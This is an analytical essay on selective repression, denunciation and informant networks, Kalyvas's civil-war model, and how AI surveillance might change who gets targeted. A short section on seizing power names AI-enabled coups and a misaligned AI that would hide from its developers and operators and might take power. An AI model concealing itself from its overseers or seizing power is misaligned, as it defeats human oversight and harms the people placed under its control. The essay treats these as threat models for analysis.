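# Selective Repression, Informant Networks and AI-Enabled Seizures of Power

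## Selective repression and the problem of identifying opponents

Selective repression means punishing individuals for what they have done or what the authorities believe they intend to do. Indiscriminate repression means punishing people for where they live or which group they belong to. Nazi Germany practised both in the same years. In May 1942 two members of the Czechoslovak resistance mortally wounded Reinhard Heydrich, the acting governor of the occupied Czech lands. German forces then surrounded the village of Lidice, shot 173 men and boys, deported most of the women and children and burned the houses. The police had come across the village's name in a letter, but according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Lidice*, no real evidence connected the inhabitants with the assassins. The police found the assassins in a Prague cathedral about a week after the massacre.

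On Christmas Eve during the battle of Stalingrad, a Berlin carpenter named Franz Mueller argued about the battle with a neighbour, who bet him ten marks that the Russians would give up the city. By March the neighbour had lost. When Mueller asked for his money, the neighbour reported him to the Gestapo, the secret state police, for undermining the army. The state executed Mueller and billed his widow for the gallows and the rope, as TIME's *International Homecoming* recounts.

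Mueller's death counts as selective repression even though he had done little more than win a bet. "Selective" describes how the authorities choose a target, and the charge can be false or trivial. *A Theory of Irregular War I*, part of Kalyvas's (2006) study of violence in civil wars, calls violence selective when its users intend to establish individual guilt. Selective violence can also be large in scale. Kalyvas cites an estimate that the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, selectively assassinated as many as 50,000 people in a decade and a half. Some cases combine collective and individual targeting. In the summer of 1944, German troops in Athens cordoned off neighbourhoods they suspected of communist activity, then had hooded local informers point out individuals.

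Selective punishment gives people a reason to stay out of politics, because doing so keeps them safe. Indiscriminate punishment removes that reason, and where a rival army is nearby it may push people towards defection, which means helping the rival of whoever controls their area. Kalyvas quotes a German report on the occupied Soviet Union in which the average citizen believes that staying with the Germans means certain death and joining the partisans probably means survival. Kalyvas (2004) argues in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* that armed groups still punish indiscriminately because it requires far fewer resources. An army needs only soldiers and fuel to burn a village, but it has to identify the insurgents there before it can punish only them.

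The identification problem is the difficulty of telling hidden opponents from everyone else. American forces in Vietnam ran nearly two million small-unit operations between 1966 and 1968, and the CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of them made contact with insurgents. Kalyvas also relays an exchange with an Indian officer in Kashmir who thought very few militants remained. Asked why the government then kept half a million men there, the officer replied, "you don't know who they are." Fighters dress as farmers, and the farmers who can identify them keep quiet out of sympathy or fear. Insurgents face a similar problem because spies hide among the villagers too.

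Away from the battlefield, opponents hide mostly their opinions. Preference falsification, or hiding one's real political views out of fear, makes outward behaviour a poor guide to loyalty. A rice farmer in the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa might attend an anti-government rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The local Vietcong reported that 90 percent of the villagers backed the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted, almost all for anti-communists.

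Governments prefer to act before potential opponents organise. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) distinguishes this preventive repression from reactive repression, which comes after protest has begun. Preventive repression includes identifying and tracking potential opponents to neutralise them early. Governments must pay for information and for agents to act on it. They also face an agency problem, because those agents may shirk, lie, refuse orders or turn on the ruler.

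The main alternative to repression is co-optation, in which a regime provides benefits such as welfare, jobs or public services so that people accept its rule. Feldstein's *How the Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices* describes a similar bargain in China, where citizens tolerate fewer freedoms as long as the economy grows. China also uses mass surveillance, so the lack of open dissent there could result from either the bargain or the surveillance.

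### Three sources of information

A ruler can identify opponents by watching people directly, listening to what others report, or drawing inferences from records. Each method's requirements depend heavily on control, which is the degree to which an actor can keep its rival out of an area and protect those who help it there.

Surveillance requires officers, time and safe streets. Kalyvas notes that an army can register inhabitants and compile lists for every locality only once it controls the area. A 1942 German report from occupied Soviet territory credited newly appointed mayors and local police, who screened everyone arriving, with preventing new partisan bands from forming. Even undisputed control does not guarantee that surveillance will produce results. The Gestapo in Würzburg put Ilse Totzke, a former music student with Jewish friends, under surveillance after repeated denunciations.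 It reached no conclusive findings until long after the war began, according to *Rescue in Würzburg*, an account by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial institution.

People report others to the authorities either as informants or through denunciations. An informant (Kalyvas prefers "informer") is someone the authorities recruit to report repeatedly and in secret. A denunciation is a report by one civilian accusing another, often a single report and often for private reasons, as in Mueller's case. Informants need pay and regular meetings with handlers, and meetings are easier to arrange in a city than in a contested countryside where everyone notices a stranger. Informants also risk being killed. During the 1980s the Irish Republican Army (IRA) executed close to forty of its own members whom it suspected of informing.

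Denunciations were far easier for the authorities to collect, and in some settings they supplied most of what the police knew. A University of Oregon page reproduces figures that the historian Robert Gellately drew from a sample of Gestapo files on friendly relations between Germans and Polish labourers. In most of the three regions, voluntary denunciations were the largest single source, and direct observation by the Gestapo was absent. In *Denunciation as a subject of historical research*, Gellately (2001) argues more generally that harsher regimes need more public involvement in surveillance, partly because they try to control more of social life.

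Denunciations are easy for the police to collect, but they let the denouncer decide whom the police look at. Bergemann (2017), in *Denunciation and Social Control*, used the early Spanish Inquisition and seventeenth-century Russia to compare two ways of obtaining them. Authorities can elicit denunciations with rewards or threats, or they can wait for people to report those they dislike. He concludes that social control works best when individuals have the most freedom to direct the coercion. Repression can therefore be effective without being accurate, because accusations that are mostly about debts and quarrels can still cow a population. This does not make the public the real police, since, as Dörner (2001) points out in *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation*, an accusation became politically significant only through what the regime did with it.

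Civilians will not inform where the other side can punish them for it, so both kinds of informing depend on protection. Torture is an attempt to get information from people who are unwilling to give it. Most of the writers Kalyvas surveys think it produces false confessions and reduces the information available from better sources, though he concedes that hard evidence is lacking.

Of the ways to identify opponents, records depend least on anyone's willingness to help at the moment of use. In older wars, these were captured papers and photographs, which Kalyvas considers hard to interpret and of limited value in contested zones. A modern state has many more records. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes how phone locations from SORM, Russia's communications-interception system, are compared with footage from city facial-recognition cameras. African Arguments' *AI and the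 New Machinery of African Repression* concludes that dictatorship used to need informants and police files, but rulers can now buy software to do some of that work.

If that is right, a ruler needs fewer people, but still needs some to run the cameras and networks, check the results and make the arrests. The need to control territory changes too, since a ruler who commands the phone companies may learn a good deal about a town with few police in it, but still needs a physical presence there to arrest anyone.

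### Seizing power and holding it

Seizing power requires different information from holding it. Plotters need to know about a fairly small set of people, such as which commanders would resist and which officials would comply, and they need to find out without alerting them. A ruler in office can search for opponents openly, but preventing others from seizing power means spotting new opponents as they appear, across the whole population and for years.

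Technology that makes opponents easier to identify mainly helps whoever controls the government. Before a takeover, the plotters have to hide, and a government with good surveillance may catch them. If they succeed, they inherit the same files and cameras. The technology could therefore make it harder for outsiders to seize power, but also help anyone who does seize it to stay in power.

Both incumbent rulers and human factions attempting a takeover might use such a technology. An incumbent starts with police, registers, tax records and perhaps informants, and mainly wants to stay in power. A faction starts with whatever its members can reach from their present posts. *AI-enabled coups* defines its subject as a small group, or even one person, using advanced AI to stage a coup, and names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try. A head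 of state who does so is both an incumbent and a plotter. The report also observes that even dictators today rely on others to maintain their power. AI might therefore matter for reasons unrelated to finding opponents, because machines could replace the soldiers and civil servants who might refuse to cooperate.

The remaining actor is a misaligned AI system, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It would begin with no police or territory, but might have access to a great many records. At the start it would have to hide from its developers and operators, so the difficulty of identifying opponents would protect it. Takeovers by a faction and by an AI system could also overlap. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who trusted AI to seize power for them would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize it for themselves.

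### The causal chain and the evidence for it

The worry about AI and repression assumes that AI supplies better information, that better information makes punishment more selective, that selective punishment reduces resistance, and that less resistance leads to firmer control. Any of these assumptions can be wrong.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, dispute that assumption with arithmetic. Suppose a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, so the base rate is ten in a million. If the system classifies both threats and non-threats correctly 99 percent of the time, its recall, the share of real threats it finds, is 99 percent. But it also flags 1 percent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000 innocent people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are real threats, is then about one in a thousand.

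They hold that no amount of computing can change this. The arithmetic is certainly fixed, but its result depends on the error rate, which can change. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms, and roughly half the people on its list would be real threats. Whether any system gets near that error rate is an empirical question. Their other objections, which don't depend on the arithmetic, are that citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection and that local officials doctor the data to please their superiors. They accept that AI can reliably confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects, which is much easier than searching millions of people for unknown opponents.

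Rulers and officials with good information about individuals may still punish people indiscriminately. During a banking crisis in the Chinese province of Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' pandemic health codes red to stop them travelling to protest. The officials had records on individuals but used them against depositors as a group. *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression*, a summary of research on autocrats' tactics, reports that civilians are at greatest risk under rulers who can easily target opponents but cannot afford patronage. A ruler who knows who the opponents are may therefore still harm other civilians if there is no money for co-optation.

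Selective punishment reduces resistance only if people believe it is selective. If they think the police arrest whomever the computer flags, accurate targeting will not reassure them. Kalyvas himself describes the claim that indiscriminate violence backfires as a conjecture, because researchers lack controlled comparisons of places with and without such violence.

A decline in visible resistance may be a poor sign of firm control, since frightened people hide their anger until they see others in the street. Firm control also does not always come from selective repression. Iran installed AI-driven cameras to enforce its dress code, yet millions of people protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded thirty thousand.

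Control also brings in information, because people talk to whoever can protect them. A correlation between good intelligence and a quiet district could therefore arise because intelligence helps keep the district quiet, because control brings in intelligence, or both.

Much of the reasoning about selectivity comes from civil wars, so how well it applies to AI has to be checked. In a civil war, frightened civilians can defect to a rival. Kalyvas allows that random violence may work for a dictator who faces no such rival, so a regime that had already eliminated every competitor might gain much less from precision than an army fighting guerrillas does. Civilians in his account also know things about their neighbours that no record contains, and they choose whether to share them, whereas cameras collect information without anyone having to inform.

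The types of evidence on these links differ considerably in strength. Formal theory shows what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether they hold. Civil war data let researchers compare villages that suffered different kinds of violence, but observers notice massacres more readily than single killings, and armies do not choose their targets at random. Police archives, such as those of the Gestapo or East Germany's Stasi, record denunciations that people are unlikely to admit to later. In his Greek fieldwork, Kalyvas found no one who openly acknowledged having denounced anyone. Such archives mostly open after a regime has fallen, so the regimes they cover are not a representative sample. Studies of digital surveillance can sometimes isolate the effect of one technology in one place, but Dragu and Lupu warn against generalizing from effects that may be local. Tests of AI systems are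 the easiest studies to repeat, but their conditions least resemble those of a real police force. Case reports can establish that something happened, but seldom how often or whether it would have happened without the software. Scenario analysis can show that a path to power is coherent and where it might fail, but it contains no observations of the event it describes, and its probabilities are judgements.

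## A theory of selective violence in civil war

Kalyvas built his theory for armed groups that want a population's obedience. He leaves aside groups that want to exterminate people or drive them out, because they follow other rules. The theory covers irregular war, which has no front line. He assumes little about what civilians believe. A small minority has firm commitments and will run large risks for them. Most people want to stay alive, and they lean towards whichever side can protect or punish them.

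### Why indiscriminate violence backfires

Threats against a whole community can give residents a reason to inform on attackers or talk them out of attacking. In March 1944, the German authorities in occupied Greece announced that after any act of sabotage they would hang three residents of the nearest village. They would spare the villagers if the saboteurs were in custody within forty-eight hours, or if the villagers could prove that they had tried to discourage the attack. Kalyvas gives five reasons why such threats tend to fail.

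Indiscriminate violence can backfire partly because people who see their neighbours killed for nothing want revenge, and some will take risks for it that they would never have taken for a cause. But anger only produces armed resistance where an organisation exists to take in recruits. Armed leftists in Argentina tried to provoke the army into indiscriminate violence, expecting the public to rise up. The army responded as they had hoped, but it also wiped them out, so angry people had no organisation to join.

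The incentives to obey are also unclear, because obedience no longer keeps people safe. In Kenya, during the Mau Mau uprising against British rule, troops often shot or clubbed people who denied having taken the rebels' oath. Armies also tend to leave after punishing a village, and the rebels then come back. In Bangladesh in 1971, a volunteer guided a Pakistani column to a rebel hideout and came home to find his three sons dead and his daughter kidnapped.

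Indiscriminate violence can even fall hardest on the uninvolved. Active rebels expect raids and sleep elsewhere, while people with nothing to hide stay at home. In Greece, a man saw a German blacklist and warned the people on it. The active communists escaped, but a former communist who had broken with the party refused to flee because he was no longer involved, and the Germans executed him.

Rebels also gain a recruiting tool. A rebellion normally suffers from free riders, who want it to win but prefer that others do the fighting. Once staying out is as dangerous as joining, free riding mostly disappears, and the rebels can offer protection in return for help. They can also withhold protection from an unfriendly village and let the army punish it for them.

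Finally, armies overestimate the ties between rebels and civilians. The German announcement assumed that villagers could influence the partisans. In April 1944 the people of Malandreni, in southern Greece, learned that partisans planned to ambush a German officer due to visit, and they asked the local Communist Party to have the attack called off. The regional boss asked the village's party secretary whether he was representing the Germans, and added that other villages had burned and that those villages had joined the partisans.

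Kalyvas has similar stories from dozens of wars, but he collected them to illustrate an argument, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. In all of them, there was also a rival strong enough to take people in, and without one people cannot change sides. In October 1941 German troops burned two villages in northern Greece, Ano Kerdilia and Kato Kerdilia, and shot all 207 of their male inhabitants. Men from the surrounding villages then formed militias to keep the partisans out, and handed a few of them over to the Germans. The partisan band was tiny and could protect nobody. By 1943 and 1944 the Greek resistance was much larger, and similar massacres no longer had this effect. Kalyvas concludes that indiscriminate violence can work where one side is far stronger than the other, which is a large exception for anyone applying the theory to an established government.

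Armies use indiscriminate violence in less favourable conditions too, mainly because it is easy to organise. An American adviser in one Vietnamese province reported firing half a million dollars' worth of howitzer ammunition in a month at targets nobody had observed. The province's entire intelligence budget was $300. The shells were expensive, but they were already in the supply system, whereas a network of people who knew the villages would have taken years to build. This ease explains why armies start using indiscriminate violence better than why they continue, and Kalyvas expects most of them to become more selective as a war goes on. Even the German army in Greece became slightly more selective. After a wave of reprisals killed more than 1,300 villagers in December 1943, commanders received orders to try to seize the perpetrator before resorting to reprisals, though they never fully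 complied.

### Helping the other side

An armed group needs names to use violence selectively. To model where the names come from, Kalyvas divides a country at war into five zones. The government has full control of one and the insurgents have full control of another. Of the three in between, the government dominates one, the insurgents dominate another, and the two sides are evenly matched in the third. The weaker side can still get into the zones that the other dominates. Kalyvas then asks what civilians and armed groups will do in each of the five zones.

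Civilians first decide whether to defect. Let *i* be what a person gains by defecting, *u* the cost of getting caught (prison, torture or death) and *p* the chance of getting caught. Defecting pays when

(1 − *p*)*i* > *pu*.

If the harm of getting caught is three times the benefit of getting away with defection, a person will defect only while the chance of getting caught is below one in four. Strong control raises that chance because the group in charge can watch people directly and neighbours will inform on them, so under full control only would-be martyrs help the other side. Defection grows as control weakens, and where the two sides are evenly matched, many villagers help both.

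### The decision to denounce

Denouncing someone is a separate decision from feeding passing guerrillas or paying their taxes, and a more dangerous one. Those acts harm nobody in particular, but a denunciation can get a specific neighbour killed, and the neighbour's family may retaliate.

Kalyvas imagines two villagers, A and B, each connected to a different side. A can denounce B to A's side, which may then kill B. A's gain from being rid of B is *x*. In a small village, though, B's relatives will probably guess who talked. Few of them would kill A with their own hands, but they can denounce A to the other side, a move that he calls counterdenunciation. The chance of this retaliation is *q*, and the cost to A of dying is *y*. A will denounce B if

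*x* ≥ *qy*.

In his simulation, Kalyvas sets *x* at 33 and *y* at 100, so A's own death is about three times as bad for A as a rival's death is good. If the chance of retaliation is 0.10, A's expected payoff is 33 − (0.10 × 100), or 23, and A denounces. If the chance is 0.50, the payoff is 33 − (0.50 × 100), or −17, and A keeps quiet. A breaks even when the chance of retaliation is 0.33.

In the full version, A's payoff is also multiplied by the probability that A's side acts on the tip and succeeds in killing B, which changes the size of the payoff but not whether it is positive. A more efficient death squad therefore does not make someone who fears retaliation more willing to inform, but protection does, because it lowers *q*.

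The chance of retaliation depends on who controls the village. Where A's side dominates, B's family cannot safely reach the other side, which would struggle to get at A anyway. A can therefore denounce B at little risk, while B dares not denounce A. The positions are reversed where B's side dominates. Where the sides are evenly matched, neither can protect its informants, so both villagers stay silent. Kalyvas compares this to mutually assured destruction between nuclear rivals. A Greek villager whose uncle had died because of local leftists told him that he never reported them to the right-wing authorities because "there were partisans roaming around the village."

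To predict silence at parity, however, Kalyvas has to assume that the expected harm from retaliation exceeds the value of getting rid of an enemy. If A hated B enough to put *x* at 60, the payoff at a retaliation risk of 0.50 would be +10, and A would denounce B even in the most contested village. The prediction therefore assumes that people usually fear death much more than they hate their neighbours. That is probably true of most villagers, but a few exceptions are enough to supply an armed group with names.

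### Where the killing happens

In Kalyvas's account, an armed group kills when the benefit *b* outweighs the backlash *v*. The benefit is firmer control, which comes partly from removing defectors but mostly from deterring others from defecting. The backlash depends on how selective the violence is and how easily people can switch sides.

The group can find defectors through denunciations or by monitoring people directly. Kalyvas assumes that direct monitoring requires "a large administrative apparatus that is unavailable when control is challenged." In contested areas the group therefore depends on what neighbours choose to tell it.

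A group with full control knows there are hardly any defectors, so it treats the denunciations it receives as private quarrels and ignores them, and people eventually stop making them. Kalyvas expects selective violence where control is dominant but incomplete, because there are real defectors and their neighbours feel safe enough to name them. Where the two sides have equal control, there are many defectors, but no one feels safe enough to name them. The group could still kill indiscriminately, but survivors could easily join the nearby rival, and that backlash would harm the group more than the killing helped it.

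| Who controls the village | Help for the rival side | Denunciations | Expected killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, fully | Almost none | Few, and the government ignores them | None by the government; any by insurgents is indiscriminate |
| Government, mostly | Some | To the government | Selective, by the government |
| Neither side | Much, to both sides | Almost none | Little by either side |
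| Insurgents, mostly | Some | To the insurgents | Selective, by the insurgents |
| Insurgents, fully | Almost none | Few, and the insurgents ignore them | None by the insurgents; any by the government is indiscriminate |

Kalyvas expects villages in the middle row, where the contest is closest, to be "oases of peace in the midst of violence," because the armed groups want to kill but cannot find out whom to target. Several other theories of conflict predict the most killing there. Later tests partly support Kalyvas's theory. Bhavnani, Miodownik and Choi (2011), in *Violence and Control in Civil Conflict*, for instance, found more selective violence under dominant but incomplete control in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza, but mixed results when they examined the zones and perpetrators separately.

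In the theory, civilians are also partly responsible for selective violence, so they have a partial veto over it. In June 1944 German troops arrested several men in the Greek town of Ermioni, accusing them of belonging to the insurgent organisation that had been running the town. An assembly of eighty townspeople met to decide whether the Germans should take fifteen local people away, and voted by secret ballot to give up more than half. The result shocked everyone, and a smaller committee asked for advice in nearby Kranidi, where the Germans had just shot six men whom the locals had handed over in the same way. Ermioni then freed all the prisoners. When the insurgents returned, the freed men helped protect the town from insurgent revenge.

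### Why belief in selection matters more than accuracy

Armed groups that rely on denunciations kill many innocent people, since neighbours lie and wartime investigators rarely check. The IRA's record suggests that selective violence can work despite these errors, even though killing the innocent is what makes indiscriminate violence backfire. A British intelligence report of 1921 concluded that all but one of the people the IRA had killed as informers had given the British no information. The British still recognised that the IRA's campaign against informers was highly effective.

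Kalyvas argues that people respond to how they believe the killers choose their victims. If they think the choice is careful, they assume that a dead neighbour must have done something, and they resolve not to do it themselves. An Algerian recalled hearing of murders by the National Liberation Front (FLN), which was fighting French rule. The Algerian was surprised to think of the victims as traitors, but reasoned that "they must have been, since the FLN executed them."

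Kalyvas thinks three things sustain this belief. Defection is usually secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the victim was guilty. Local agents make it plausible that the group knows what goes on, whether or not they report anything useful. Those agents can also stop the most obvious mistakes. A rebel committee member in a Greek village told Kalyvas about a young man who had fallen in love with a girl and kept denouncing her brother because he had interfered. The committee member ignored the accusations because he knew this history, which a stranger would not have known.

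Kalyvas doubts that a group can kill people at random while pretending to select them for long, although the theory would seem to make this the easiest strategy. A convincing pretence needs the same local network as real selection, and without it the group will sooner or later kill somebody whom the whole village knows to be loyal. People can therefore keep believing that the killings are selective despite many errors, as long as they cannot recognise them as errors. One of the main complaints in areas under the Vietcong was that they killed people whom the villagers knew to be innocent.

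### Replacing the neighbour with a machine

Kalyvas did not model a machine that identifies opponents, so applying his equations to one extends his theory beyond his evidence. To make that extension, suppose that software supplies B's name from phone records or camera footage, and A says nothing.

The condition *x* ≥ *qy* then stops limiting the supply of names. Identifying B by machine does not require anyone to hold a grudge, so *x* is irrelevant. No neighbour has denounced B, so B's family has no neighbour to denounce in return, and *q* and *y* are irrelevant too. At parity, where fear had kept everyone quiet, the side that owns the machine now has a list of names and can punish selectively. This lowers the expected backlash *v*, and the most peaceful villages in Kalyvas's table may become violent.

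In the original model, the chance of getting caught defecting, *p*, falls as control weakens, because direct monitoring requires a local administration. If the government can monitor a phone network from the capital, *p* may stay high in districts it does not hold. Gohdes (2020) similarly argues in *Repression Technology* that surveillance of internet traffic allows more targeted repression, particularly in areas outside a regime's full control.

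In a review of later research, *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2012) relaxes the assumption that matters most here, accepting that information need not come mainly from local denunciations. Paramilitaries in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja killed selectively in neighbourhoods that guerrillas nearly controlled, getting most of their intelligence from guerrillas who had changed sides. Israel and the government of South Vietnam also obtained names in areas where their rivals were strong. Kalyvas attributes this partly to overwhelming resources, which let an armed group interrogate or threaten people instead of relying on willing denouncers. These cases show that a rich and powerful side can do without voluntary local informants, but not that it can do without human sources, since most of the methods he lists still depend on making somebody talk.

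A newer version of the theory makes the effect of better identification easier to trace. *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa 2025) leaves out the two villagers and considers only an armed group and a potential defector. When somebody defects, the group notices that something has happened and looks for a culprit. It identifies the right person with probability *p*, then decides whether to kill the suspect. The reward for defecting is *r*, on a scale where the defector's death is a loss of 1. The group loses *s* if the defector gets away with it and a further *c* if it kills an innocent person. The group kills suspects only if *p* is above *c*/(*s* + *c*), because below that level it would kill the wrong person too often. People defect only if *p* is no higher than *r*/(1 + *r*), because above that level the risk is too great. Killing therefore happens only when *p* is between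 these two thresholds.

Kikuta and colleagues set *p* equal to the group's level of control, but identification software would break that link. With the illustrative values *s* = 0.8, *c* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.20 and 0.33. Without software, a group with 10 percent control of a village identifies defectors 10 percent of the time and lets its suspects go. If software raises that rate to 30 percent, the group starts killing people, most of them innocent. If software raises it to 60 percent, the killing stops, but only because nobody dares to defect. In this model, a mediocre identification system is therefore deadlier than either a useless one or a good one.

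The model simplifies an AI system's task in one respect, because it assumes that the group starts looking for defectors only after an actual defection has alerted it. The group therefore never has to search a whole population for people who have done nothing yet.

Technology might also lead more people to inform, even if it identified no suspects itself. Kalyvas assumes that a victim's family can work out who talked. Soldiers already try to prevent this. In one Iraqi town, a woman whispered to soldiers that her neighbour had grenades, and after searching the neighbour's house they made a show of searching hers as well. If people came to believe that cameras and phones found most suspects, the authorities could claim that a computer had identified anyone an informer named. Informers would then face less risk of retaliation, and people who had kept quiet out of fear might begin to talk. The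 technology would then add to human denunciations rather than replace them, including the usual false ones motivated by disputes over cows and land.

### What the substitution leaves out

Kikuta and colleagues use *p* both for identifying a defector and for succeeding in killing one, which is reasonable when both depend on control. Software improves only the identification. If it names the right person nine times in ten, but patrols can reach only one in five of the people it names, a defector's chance of punishment is 18 percent, still below the 33 percent needed for deterrence in the example above. A group willing to kill from a distance could close some of that gap with missiles or drones.

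Retaliation remains a risk, but it shifts from the neighbour who informs to the people who run the surveillance system, such as the technician who services the phone mast, the analyst who checks the matches and the officer who goes to the suspect's home. Each must weigh that risk against a salary, much as a villager weighs it against the chance to settle a grudge. A government may be able to protect these people more easily than a witness in every village, because there are fewer of them and they can live in fenced compounds. Equipment in the contested area lacks this protection, so insurgents who cannot find an informer can still attack a phone mast.

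The machine also has nobody like the committee member who knew about the girl and her brother. It may produce fewer malicious accusations, but it can make mistakes that a whole village recognises at once, which destroy people's belief that the violence is selective. But people may also believe a computer has more information than it does, and then it could deter them even while being wrong most of the time. The theory gives reasons to expect both effects but no way to tell which would be larger. A town like Ermioni also could not vote on whom to hand over if its people had never handled the list.

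### Simplifications in the original theory

Kalyvas's theory includes only two armed actors. He argues that even in wars with many factions, usually only two of them contest a given village. That is often true, but the assumption fits badly where rebel factions also compete with each other, as Fatah and Hamas did in the Palestinian territories.

The model is also static. In it, villagers judge the present risk reasonably well and act as though the current balance of control will last. Kalyvas offers some support for this, including the account of a BBC correspondent, kidnapped by Greek rebels in the late 1940s, who found that the peasants could look only a few weeks ahead. Stored data would make the assumption harder to defend. A villager who helps one side now leaves traces that the other side can search if it takes the village next year, so a prudent villager would have to consider who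 might hold the records later as well as who controls the village now.

The model takes control as given, the result of earlier fighting and military resources. Kikuta and colleagues object that armed groups often bargain over control, openly or tacitly. In their version, a group that expects violence against civilians to work better than battle will settle for partial control and enforce it by killing defectors. A tool that made defectors easier to identify might therefore lead a group to stop fighting its rival and start killing civilians who help the rival. This would reduce deaths among soldiers but perhaps increase them among civilians.

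Kalyvas counts only killings, and this is the simplification that matters most for judging governments. He notes that violence in areas of full control is likely to take other forms, such as imprisonment. So a regime that has beaten every armed rival could jail thousands of opponents without producing any event the model is meant to predict. Kalyvas regards the logic of state terror as fundamentally at odds with that of civil war, because a ruler without a rival can turn power directly into violence.

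## Theories of information and repression in dictatorships

A ruler who has beaten every armed rival no longer has to worry that people will join the other side, but may still face mass protest or a coup. Besley and Persson, in *The Logic of Political Violence*, place this situation between peace and civil war. In their model, a government and an opposition each decide how much to spend on armed force, and the winner controls the state's revenue. If that revenue is small compared with wages, neither side arms. If it is larger, only the government arms, which counts as repression, and if it is larger still, the opposition arms too. Violence happens because the winner cannot credibly promise to share the revenue, not because either side lacks information. A ruler who could identify every opponent would therefore still have a reason to repress, and better information would mainly change who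 suffers and how much the repression costs.

### Hidden opinions and sudden revolutions

In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled sixteen months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, had told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere for him to live once his permission to stay in France ended. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) explains such surprises by preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their political preferences in public.

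In Kuran's model, everyone publicly backs either the government or the opposition. Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for backing a side, which become more favorable as that side grows, against the discomfort of lying about what they think. They ignore their own effect on the outcome, because one voice hardly matters. Each person therefore has a tipping point, which is how large the opposition must seem before they will join it. People who hate the government most have the lowest tipping points.

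In a hypothetical village of ten people, each person will protest once a certain number of others are protesting. That number is 0 for the first person, 1 for the second, and so on up to 9. The first person starts, the second joins, and each new protester brings out the next until all ten are protesting. In a second village, one person will also start alone, but the other nine will each join only once two others are protesting. These villagers are on average much more willing to protest, yet nobody joins the first protester. Macy and Evtushenko work through a similar case, in which protest spreads through the less willing group but not the more willing one.

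Total discontent is therefore a poor guide to whether people will revolt. In one of Kuran's examples, the government has unanimous public support but would lose all of it if people came to believe that more than 20 percent had joined the opposition. Below that figure, the movement dies out. Because people keep quiet, neither the ruler, the opposition's leaders nor the people themselves can see how close the country is to revolt. Kuran told Mounk, in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, that tens of people had set themselves on fire before the Tunisian street vendor whose death set off the Arab Spring, but that someone filmed his act and enough Tunisians could relate to it.

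A ruler who knew everyone's tipping point could prevent nearly the whole protest in the first village by arresting either of the two people who would come out first. Arresting the last person to join would still leave nine people in the street. But a tipping point is harder to observe than an opinion, because it depends on what someone would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen, and even that person may not know it.

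### Buying off everyone or arresting a few

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* presents Xu's theory of what rulers do when digital surveillance reduces their uncertainty about which citizens oppose them. Xu distinguishes this from citizens' uncertainty about how many others share their views, which makes it hard for citizens to act together.

Xu's theory, which is presented without a formal model, divides opponents into radicals, who are likely to organise protests, and moderates, who may join them. A ruler could in principle punish or pay either group. Xu rules out mass indiscriminate repression as an everyday tool because it invites sanctions, damages the economy, provokes a backlash and may split the elite. Paying only the radicals also works badly, because they are expensive to buy off and favouring some citizens provokes protest among the rest. Neither side can trust the other, since the ruler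 may stop paying once the danger passes and the radicals may take the money and organise anyway.

That leaves two practical policies. A ruler who cannot tell radicals from moderates provides public goods such as welfare and schools to everyone. The radicals remain hostile, but the moderates are content enough to stay at home, and the radicals cannot do much without them. A ruler who can identify the radicals arrests them and spends less on everyone else. Better surveillance should therefore increase targeted arrests and reduce public goods, and Xu reports this pattern in Chinese counties.

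To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose a country has one million citizens, of whom 1,000 are radicals. Public goods that keep the moderates at home cost 10 per citizen, or 10 million in total. Each arrest costs 2,000, including trial and imprisonment. The police arrest every radical (100 percent recall) but also some people who are not radicals.

| Precision | People arrested | Arrested by mistake | Cost of arrests |
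|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 2 million |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4 million |
| 20% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 20 million |

Arrests become the cheaper policy once precision passes 20 percent, even though nearly four out of five prisoners may then be harmless. Passing that threshold still requires an accurate system, because only one in a thousand citizens is a radical. The police must wrongly flag fewer than 4,000 of the other 999,000 people, or about 0.4 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, they would make nearly 11,000 arrests at a cost of 22 million, and building schools would still be cheaper.

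The break-even point also depends on the cost of an arrest. If automated paperwork and faster courts cut that cost to 500, the ruler breaks even at a precision of 5 percent, when 19 of every 20 prisoners are harmless. Technology that makes punishment cheaper can therefore make it profitable for a ruler to be less careful, even if identification does not improve.

The example assumes that a mistaken arrest only wastes money, which biases it in favour of arrests. At 20 percent precision, 4,000 arrests are mistaken. If one in four of these turns a friend or relative into a radical, the campaign creates 1,000 radicals, as many as it removed. The example also assumes that moderates' opinions don't change when their schools and clinics get worse. Xu's argument depends on a similar assumption, that moderates without radicals to lead them remain harmless even after the government stops spending money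 to win their goodwill.

Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships without large oil or mineral revenues, and assumes that a protest needs radicals to succeed. The Egyptian uprising of 2011 fits that assumption poorly. Moderate liberals and conservatives started it, and the Muslim Brotherhood and the Salafis, among President Mubarak's harshest critics, joined last. If the police had arrested the people most hostile to the regime, they might have missed those who started the revolt.

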